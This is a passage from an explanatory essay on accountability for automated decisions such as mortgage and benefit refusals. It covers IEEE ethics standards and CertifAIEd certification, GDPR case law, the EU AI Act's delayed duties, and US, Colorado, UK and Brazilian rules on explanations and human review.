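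Companies have tried to blame their software for its mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

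The same approach suits AI agents. The organisation that deploys an agent can set limits in advance, such as allowing it to grant refunds of up to £200 but never to stop a benefit, log each action, and appoint someone with the authority to suspend it. That person can justify the limits, the tests and how quickly she reacted when something went wrong, though not every step the agent takes.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

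In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and believe that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

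Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The executives' stated positions differ less than the headlines suggested, since none of them called for AI to rule. Amodei's distinction is useful for clear cases but harder to apply to the decisions of banks and benefits offices. Assessing one mortgage application looks like a task, but if one model assesses nearly all of a country's applications, whoever controls it largely determines who can buy a home, which is closer to governing. Robodebt's division by 26 was also a task, but it became closer to governing when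 the government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

"Keeping humans in charge" is similarly vague, because it could describe a minister who can withdraw a system or a clerk who approves its output all day. Bovens's definition tests more precisely whether someone will still have to answer for decisions. An advanced AI might explain its decisions and respond to questions better than any official. Lechterman notes that some philosophers think it could also face sanctions, since people can modify or delete it. If people gave up that power, the AI could still explain its decisions, but no forum could act on the explanations.

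## How IEEE turns the principles into standards and certificates

A bank can endorse transparency and accountability without changing how it decides mortgage applications. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI ethics had adopted principles much like those of medicine but lacked the conditions that make them work there. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while a private developer's main duty is to shareholders. Doctors also have centuries of professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into hospital policy. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, but most software engineers don't need one, and the heaviest penalty IEEE can impose on a member is expulsion.

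Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what to do. In the Compas dispute, for example, both sides were defending fairness. His comparison with medicine applies less to banks than to AI developers in general, because banks usually need a licence and answer to regulators. But the people who build a bank's model may work for a supplier that nobody licenses.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ethics code of the ACM, another large association of computing professionals. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to copy an employer's code to a personal drive in order to work at home. About half saw the ethics code, while the others read only that their fictional company had strong ethical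 standards. Seeing the ethics code made no statistically significant difference to their answers in any situation.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In one situation involving intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of those who did not, and even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may help explain the mixed results. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

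### How IEEE makes a standard

IEEE responds to vague principles by writing standards that an assessor can check. Its standards board authorises a project, unpaid volunteers draft the text, a balloting group votes on it, and the board decides whether to approve it. For IEEE 7000, which covers ethical concerns during system design, this process ran from June 2016 to June 2021. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition, lists 43 working group members and 77 voters, with 18 people on both lists. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active, with no revision under way, and lets anyone read it for free.

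Using an IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary". IEEE 7000 becomes binding only through a law or contract, for example when a bank's contract requires a software supplier to follow it. A company that follows the standard may still break the law. IEEE says it does not test the soundness of the judgments in its standards. The vote therefore shows that a group of specialists found the method acceptable, but does not show that the method works.

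### Designing the mortgage system under IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 sets out a process for companies to follow when designing a system, but does not specify what the system must do. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, with Spiekermann as vice-chair. A specialist called a "value lead" guides the process, but managers and engineers share responsibility for it.

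The bank begins by describing how it will use the system and whom the system will affect. Besides applicants and loan officers, this could include people who live in districts where few residents can get a loan. The project team and representatives of these groups then answer three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: What good and harm would the system do if many people used it? An applicant might point out that if every bank bought the same model, she would have nowhere else to apply.
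- Virtue ethics: How would it affect people's character in the long term? Loan officers might lose the habit of judging cases for themselves.
- Duty ethics: Which of their own principles do team members most want society to keep? One might be that nobody should lose a home because of where she was born.

Where the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

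The team groups the answers into core values, such as fairness, and more specific qualities of each value. It then draws on law and philosophy to add what the stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the values. They have to consider, among other things, whether the bank is using people merely as a means and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking.

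Next, the team turns each value into requirements, preferably with a testable threshold. It asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is. A numbered document called the value register links these steps. The table shows what one chain might look like.

| Step | Entry in the bank's value register |
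|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness |
| Value quality | Old addresses do not count against an applicant |
| Requirement | Replacing the old addresses in 100 test files changes at most one decision |
| Threat | A supplier's update brings the addresses back into the model |
| Control | Engineers repeat the test before every release |

In the paired test described earlier, new addresses changed 24 of 100 decisions, so that model would fail by a wide margin. An auditor could use the register to find out who approved the requirement and whether anyone ran the test. Some requirements, such as employing enough staff to hear appeals, apply to the organisation rather than the software.

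However, the bank chooses the threshold. A bank that allowed 30 changed decisions in 100 could follow the same steps and still launch the discriminatory model. Critics of that choice could at least cite a document, but only if the bank let them see it.

Spiekermann and Winkler do not want teams to start from a ready-made list of principles, and the five requirements would be such a list. They describe an exercise in which students considered a shop's plan to track the location of its elderly customers. Students who had read a list of values that included privacy named privacy as the main issue. Other students, who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, found that customers cared most about getting help quickly. The comparison doesn't show that the list narrowed the first group's thinking, because only the second group met the customers. Still, mortgage applicants might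 also care most about something outside the five requirements, such as a quick answer or the chance to explain unusual circumstances. The bank considers the law and existing ethical guidelines when it ranks the values, so applicants' preference for speed should not displace explanations.

The evidence that the method improves systems is thin. In three case studies, each participant named 16 to 19 values on average, and students found 54 ways in which a telemedicine platform could violate people's values. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These figures count ideas, some of which may be trivial, and do not show that anyone built a better product. When another project tried the method after the company had already set its business purpose, managers were reluctant to change course. The technology chief of UNICEF's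 Yoma platform said that the method changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier paper on the approach, says that whether the approach can succeed "is unknown".

### Standards for bias, safe failure and explanation

A bank that has listed fairness in its register still needs a way to check for bias. IEEE (2025) lists IEEE 7003-2024, its standard on algorithmic bias, as active and published in January 2025. The standard centres on a "bias profile", in which a company records its decisions about bias throughout a system's life. According to DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), the company identifies who could suffer from bias, checks whether its data represent them and watches for changes after launch. None of the steps in the law firm's summary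 sets a maximum gap between groups.

The IEEE 7003 working group distinguishes productive bias from harmful bias. For example, a credit model should favour people who are likely to repay, but not people who grew up in prosperous districts. The standard also includes guidance on setting the limits within which a system has been shown to work, which helps with predictability.

IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, which means designing a system to cause as little harm as possible when something goes wrong. IEEE (2024) lists it as active since July 2024. The original plan, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, included procedures for rating a system's ability to fail safely on a scale from weak to strong. That scale does not appear in the published summary. In November 2024, IEEE authorised a follow-on project, *Standard for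 Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which covers how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally.

Safe failure is easier to define for a robot, which can often just stop, than for a mortgage system. If a lender stops deciding applications, buyers may lose the homes they have made offers on. A better fail-safe is for the system to pass unfamiliar applications to loan officers, provided the bank has kept enough trained ones.

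IEEE has made less progress on explainability. Its guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, is active, but IEEE guides offer suggestions rather than mandatory requirements. IEEE has not yet published its *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would define what a system needs to count as partially or fully explainable. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* dates the project to February 2021 and shows that it had not reached the draft stage by July 2024. IEEE gave the project its current authorisation in November 2025.

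The table matches these documents to the five requirements. None of the published standards discussed here is mainly about auditability or human accountability.

| Requirement | Closest IEEE work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | IEEE 7001 | No minimum level for a given use |
| Explainability | Part of IEEE 7001; the IEEE 2894 guide | The standard for explainable systems is unfinished |
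| Predictability | IEEE 7009 on failures; IEEE 7003 on limits of use | Nothing on whether applicants can foresee a decision |
| Auditability | Records under IEEE 7000 and 7003; certifiers' levels in IEEE 7001 | No standard of its own |
| Human accountability | Roles and value register under IEEE 7000 | No standard of its own |

### What CertifAIEd checks

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A company submits a product, service or system for assessment and may display a mark if it passes. The assessors are individuals IEEE has authorised after training, or partner firms such as TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. IEEE certifies individual professionals under the same name, so a consultant's certificate does not mean anyone has assessed her employer's software.

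The criteria are not a standard, and IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* and *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* both carry the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Small groups of volunteer experts wrote the two specifications. They listed what promotes and what undermines each principle, then turned these factors into requirements and the evidence needed to show they are met. The factors they listed as undermining accountability include missing records and "rubber stamping", by which they mean doing the minimum needed to appear to conform.

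The table shows three of the requirements in shortened form.

| Requirement | Evidence for the assessor | Use in the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Log the outcome for every input, and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit | Logs of inputs and outcomes | An auditor can find a refused applicant's file and score |
| Let users challenge a decision effectively and efficiently | A mechanism for challenging decisions | An applicant can report that the bank has her debts wrong |
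| Show that people can oversee the system and intervene throughout its life | A protocol for intervening, managers' approval of the intended use, a chart of who is responsible | The bank can say who has the power to suspend the model |

These items are much easier to check than a principle such as "accountability". The first supports auditability and the third supports human accountability, neither of which has its own standard. The transparency criteria also require consistent and predictable behaviour. But most of the evidence is documents. An assessor can confirm that a bank has an appeals form, but the published list does not require the bank to show how many appeals succeeded.

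Each group of requirements receives a score from 1 to 5, and 3 is normally a pass. The specifications give no rule for combining the requirements into that score. The group on confidence in the system's behaviour, for instance, covers eight requirements, including the logs. If an assessor averaged them, a bank that scored 4 on seven and 1 on the logs would get (7 × 4 + 1) ÷ 8, or about 3.6, and pass without usable logs. The assessor can prevent this by recording the lack of usable logs as a critical finding, which the specifications treat separately from the score. The result therefore depends heavily on the assessor's judgment.

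Assessors first rate the system's risk. High-impact systems must meet every requirement, while low-impact ones must meet only a small subset. IEEE's accountability specification lists algorithmic banking, insurance and hiring decisions among the uses that need human review throughout a system's life, whereas a thermostat needs it mainly at the design stage. This suggests that a mortgage model should have to meet every requirement.

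### The certified email sorter and customs software

Public accounts describe at least two certified products, neither of which decides whether a person gets a loan, a benefit or a job. The first belongs to Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's city-owned utility and transport group. It sorts the more than 1,000 customer emails that the group's energy company receives each day into about 15 categories. Staff then read every email and decide what to do. The software saves roughly one person's working day of sorting, and an error may do little more than send an email to the wrong team.

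Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, described the assessment in an article for IEEE. Five IEEE experts first rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk low and chose accountability as the most relevant of the four sets of criteria. The company then had to provide evidence on 43 points, from error analysis to human authority. It submitted a 150-page "Case for Ethics" containing technical documents, screenshots, minutes of meetings and organisation charts. The experts commented on each point, suggested improvements and approved the certificate.

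In November 2021, IEEE announced that the City of Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark. IEEE had examined one email sorter against part of one set of criteria, not the city's use of AI in general. The full report does not seem to be public. Digital Austria (2022) published slides that list a few of the 43 criteria and the types of evidence, but not the experts' findings. A reader asked for the report under Schabus's article and received no visible reply.

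The second product is customs software from Digicust, an Austrian start-up. According to *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), a press release reprinted by Euro Security, the assessment took about a year and was TÜV SÜD's first under the programme. The release describes the certificate as proof of Digicust's efforts, but gives no scores and mentions no changes to the software.

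Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in the certificate's success. Schabus writes that the experts gave many useful suggestions, which is plausible, and gathering 150 pages of evidence probably made the company look at its system more closely. But neither account compares errors or complaints before and after certification, and there seems to be no published study of whether certified systems treat people better than similar uncertified ones. A study could compare lenders that adopt the scheme with similar lenders that do not, and measure how many refusals each group reverses on appeal and how quickly it corrects wrong data. Companies that volunteer may already be more careful, so the study would also need figures from before certification.

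A certificate also becomes less reliable as technology, law and expectations change, as IEEE's specifications acknowledge. If a bank retrains its model every month, the model could soon behave quite differently from the version the assessors saw.

### Certifying the organisation instead

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is better suited to systems that change because it covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that an organisation uses for its AI systems, including new versions. An auditor would ask whether the bank has a procedure for finding bias, has put someone in charge of it and acts on the results, while a CertifAIEd assessor would ask for evidence about the mortgage system itself.

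The drawback is that the mortgage model itself may go untested. Neither certificate covers individual decisions, so an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused would still have to appeal to the bank, a regulator or a court.

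## Which of the requirements the law imposes

Where a refused applicant lives largely determines what she can demand from a bank, a regulator or a court. In the European Union, she can find out how an automated decision about her was made and have a person review it. In the United States, a lender must tell her its main reasons for refusing credit. None of the laws described here requires lenders to make their decisions predictable to the people they assess.

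### When a credit score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The article covers simple arithmetic like Robodebt's as well as neural networks. It permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must include at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

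A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The leading judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

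Article 22 applies if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it affects the person seriously enough. The CJEU held that a "decision" can include calculating how likely someone is to repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. For the seriousness of the effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score is therefore itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

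The court's best argument is that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. After the ruling, a credit agency whose scores largely settle the outcome needs one of the three justifications. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law validly supplied one.

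The German provision also bears on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case. It forbids lenders to use scores calculated only from address data, and it requires that people be told before anyone uses their addresses in a score. A bank that combined old addresses with income and debts, and told applicants so, could satisfy both rules and still put black applicants at a disadvantage. Those applicants would need discrimination law to challenge that.

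The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. It surely applies if a bank departs from the score in one case in 100. Whether it applies if the bank's staff depart from the score in 30 cases in 100 is much less clear, and the court set no percentage. The court also did not consider whether the departures improve the decisions, so an agency might escape Article 22 because a bank's loan officers often overrule its scores, even if this makes the decisions worse.

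Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

### What the applicant is entitled to know

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of its introductory text, which is not binding by itself.

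An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the enforcing court didn't know exactly what to order, so it asked the CJEU.

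According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. A detailed description of every step is not enough either.

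The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. The invented lender whose formula uses only income and debt could tell the refused applicant that it used only those two figures, and that it would have approved her if her debts had been £10,000 instead of £15,000. On its own, a counterfactual like the second statement can hide the factor that matters most. The duty to say which data the system used makes that factor harder to hide, because a bank whose model also uses old addresses would have to disclose this.

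Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but a company that wants to withhold something must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Review by an authority or court resembles the "public interest steward" that *Ethically Aligned Design* proposed, except that the reviewer doesn't see the secret until the applicant complains. The review depends on authorities having staff who can tell whether a weight in a scoring model is worth protecting.

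The applicant has to ask for an explanation under Article 15, and she is entitled to one only if the decision was solely automated. If a loan officer considers the score and makes the real decision herself, the applicant can still obtain her personal data but not necessarily the reasons for the refusal.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or job applications, and tools that help courts apply the law. Credit systems used to detect financial fraud are exempt. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells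 it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that uses a scoring model it bought is a deployer, while a bank that builds and uses its own is both provider and deployer.

| Article | What it requires | Who receives the benefit first | Start date for loans, benefits and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically records events while it operates | Anyone who monitors or investigates it | 2 December 2027 |
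| 13 | The provider supplies instructions that let the deployer interpret and use the output | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The deployer's staff | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, with doubts explained below |

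Article 12 supports auditability, but it gives a detailed minimum list of what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, including credit systems, the log must make their operation traceable to a degree that suits their purpose. A sensible provider would record the inputs, the output and the model version. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law requires longer, so an applicant who first suspects discrimination after a year may find that the log no longer exists.

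Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer, through instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. The instructions may help a loan officer answer an applicant's questions, but the applicant has no right to read them. A separate duty, which also starts in December 2027, requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them.

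Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a bank could appoint a trained and authorised overseer who rarely catches the system's mistakes.

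Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit systems, the provider does this check itself, under a procedure called "internal control". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that, among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The provider must still prepare technical documents for the authorities, including signed test reports and accuracy figures for particular groups, and sign a declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and function. These papers would help an investigator find out who approved a faulty model, but no independent auditor has to see them before the bank starts using the system to turn down applicants.

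### What the omnibus postponed

The duties for loans, benefits and jobs were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

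Some parts of the Act already apply, including its prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 a bank has also had to make sure that customers know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. None of these provisions requires the bank to tell an applicant why a scoring model turned her down.

It is less certain whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, already applies. The omnibus delays only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, applicants have had the right since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the omnibus delayed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Commission's timeline does not list Article 86 among the rules that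 authorities can now enforce.

Article 111 weakens the right further, at least for now. If a high-risk system is already in use before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if its design later changes significantly. The only exception is for the Act's prohibitions. Every credit model in use today predates the rules, so a literal reading of Article 111 gives a bank a good defence against an Article 86 request, even if the right formally exists. The contrary argument is that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 could easily have added it to the list. Until a court or the Commission settles this, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR if her decision was solely automated.

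Under Article 111, a bank could install a mortgage model in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for as long as it made no significant change to the design. Banks and regulators will probably disagree about whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

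The omnibus also adds Article 4a, which allows both providers and deployers to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Testing a model for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, and gaps in such data made many of New York City's bias audits inconclusive. Providers and deployers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be sufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Union states expressly that this permission does not oblige deployers to test for bias.

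### Where the harmonised standards stand

Legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEEE 7001 isn't a harmonised standard, so following it creates no such presumption.

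European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes delays in the standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development. A bank can therefore find a European standard for how its AI supplier should organise its work, but not yet one for what logs should contain or how to test human oversight.

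Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus changed little of substance and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who want stronger protection can also object to the delay, since applicants lose 16 months of rights while companies still don't have the standards. The extra time would be worthwhile if the standards arrive well before December 2027, but that is hard to count on after two missed deadlines.

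### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. This helps an applicant whom a bank refused through an unlawful automated process, but it is less useful if the process was lawful and the model was wrong.

Europe's new product liability rules will not fill that gap. Member states must apply them to products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product, make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and let courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But they cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who lost a house purchase because of a faulty credit model can't use them, because the loss is purely financial.

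In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. An applicant claiming for a lawful but careless refusal therefore depends on national law and may have to prove both the carelessness and its effect without seeing the model.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the statute, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy.

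The lender in the example could satisfy these rules with "debts too high", if that was an actual principal reason. It would not have to tell the applicant that debts of £10,000 would have been low enough, and the official commentary on the regulation does not require it to explain how a factor counted against her. European law entitles her to a fuller account. But the American duty is broader in another way, because it applies whether a person or a program decides, so the applicant does not have to prove that nobody reviewed her file.

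The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces these rules against many lenders. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew that official interpretation in May 2025, but the statute and the duty in Regulation B remain in place, so a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone still has a legal problem.

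National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the agency restated the old position in a new circular on 5 May 2026, but this is doubtful. The circular it describes closely matches the withdrawn one, and Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers* describes a CFPB policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. Lenders should treat the regulation as the source of the duty.

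NCLC, an American consumer law organisation, reports that the agency's new version of Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed liability for disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms one group, even without intending to discriminate. It is the obvious doctrine to use against a bank whose model refuses black applicants because of old addresses. Housing groups have asked a federal court to strike down the change. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015, but a borrower seeking a car loan cannot use it.

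American law entitles an applicant to know why she was refused, but it has become less useful to an auditor who shows that the reasons for refusal disadvantage one group more than others.

### Colorado and the federal challenge to state laws

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to carry out regular impact assessments. It would also have let people who received an adverse decision learn the reasons, correct their data and appeal. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

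The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments but keeps the parts that an individual can use. A company must give notice when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as credit, housing or employment. After an adverse result, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for human review. The law therefore preserves much of explainability and some human accountability, but it gives up duties that might have uncovered bias before anyone complained.

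The federal government is trying to discourage state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws they judge burdensome, and cited Colorado's law as a harmful example. Only the state itself, Congress or a court can set aside a state statute, but the order can still influence legislators, who may pass a more modest law to avoid a lawsuit.

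### Britain's looser rule on automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets companies make most significant decisions automatically on ordinary legal grounds, such as their legitimate interests. They no longer need to show that a decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

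Companies must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The statute now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". A bank should therefore still be covered by the rules if its employee approves every output without reading the file, although the word "meaningful" leaves much room for dispute.

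The change affects whether a bank may automate a decision more than it affects what the bank owes the applicant afterwards. The practical difference may be small for a mortgage, because a European bank could often rely on the contract exception anyway. It is larger for a company that scores people it has no contract with. British courts can consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but do not have to follow them.

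Guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute goes into more detail, describing six types of explanation for AI decisions. They cover the reasons for the decision, the name of a responsible person, which data the organisation used, how it ensured fairness, how well the system performs, and what effects it may have. This is more than the CJEU required of Dun & Bradstreet. But the guidance is not a statutory code, so a bank that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaches the underlying legislation. The ICO put the guidance under review after the 2025 Act.

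### Brazil's audit for trade secrets

Brazil's general data protection law, in force since 2020, borrows much from the GDPR but handles secrecy differently. Under Article 20, people can request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. The company must provide clear information about its criteria and procedures on request, but it may withhold commercial secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

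None of the other laws described here connects explainability to auditability in this way. In the mortgage case, a European authority handling a secrecy dispute must at most decide what the applicant is allowed to see. A Brazilian authority could investigate whether the model treats black applicants worse, which is what the applicant most needs someone to find out. The weakness is the word "may", which lets the authority decline to investigate.

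Brazil also omits human review, a safeguard that Europe and Britain have. The original text promised review by a natural person, but the government removed those words, and when Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, the president vetoed it. A bank that refuses an application can apparently answer a request for review by running another program. A well-designed second program might catch more errors than some human reviewers do, but nobody at the bank would have had to justify the refusal.

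### Whether any law requires predictability

European law comes closest to requiring predictability, but mostly by requiring accuracy. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and its recital 71 calls for suitable statistical methods and as few errors as possible. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently" in those respects.

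A system can meet that standard and still be unpredictable to the people it assesses. If a retrained model makes as many mistakes as before but about different people, its accuracy is consistent, but some applicants would have received a different answer a month earlier.

The AI Act does more to help lenders know where the system will fail. The technical documents must describe the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. A lender could use them to decide which applications its staff should handle, but applicants have no right to the documents.

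Article 13 of the GDPR is probably the most useful provision for applicants. A company that collects an applicant's data for a solely automated decision must tell her about the logic involved and the likely consequences before the decision, which could help her plan. The CJEU interpreted the same wording in another provision in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but that case concerned a refusal that had already happened. A company can hardly describe in advance how different data would change an individual result, and it can probably comply with a general description that doesn't let her work out her own chances.

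European human rights law also requires that when public bodies interfere with private life, the legal rules allowing it are clear enough for people to foresee how officials will apply them. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it was not transparent enough for people to check how the system worked. This requirement is closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted, since it protects people's ability to plan. But it applies to the rules that authorise government systems, so it does not help someone whose mortgage depends on a private lender's model.

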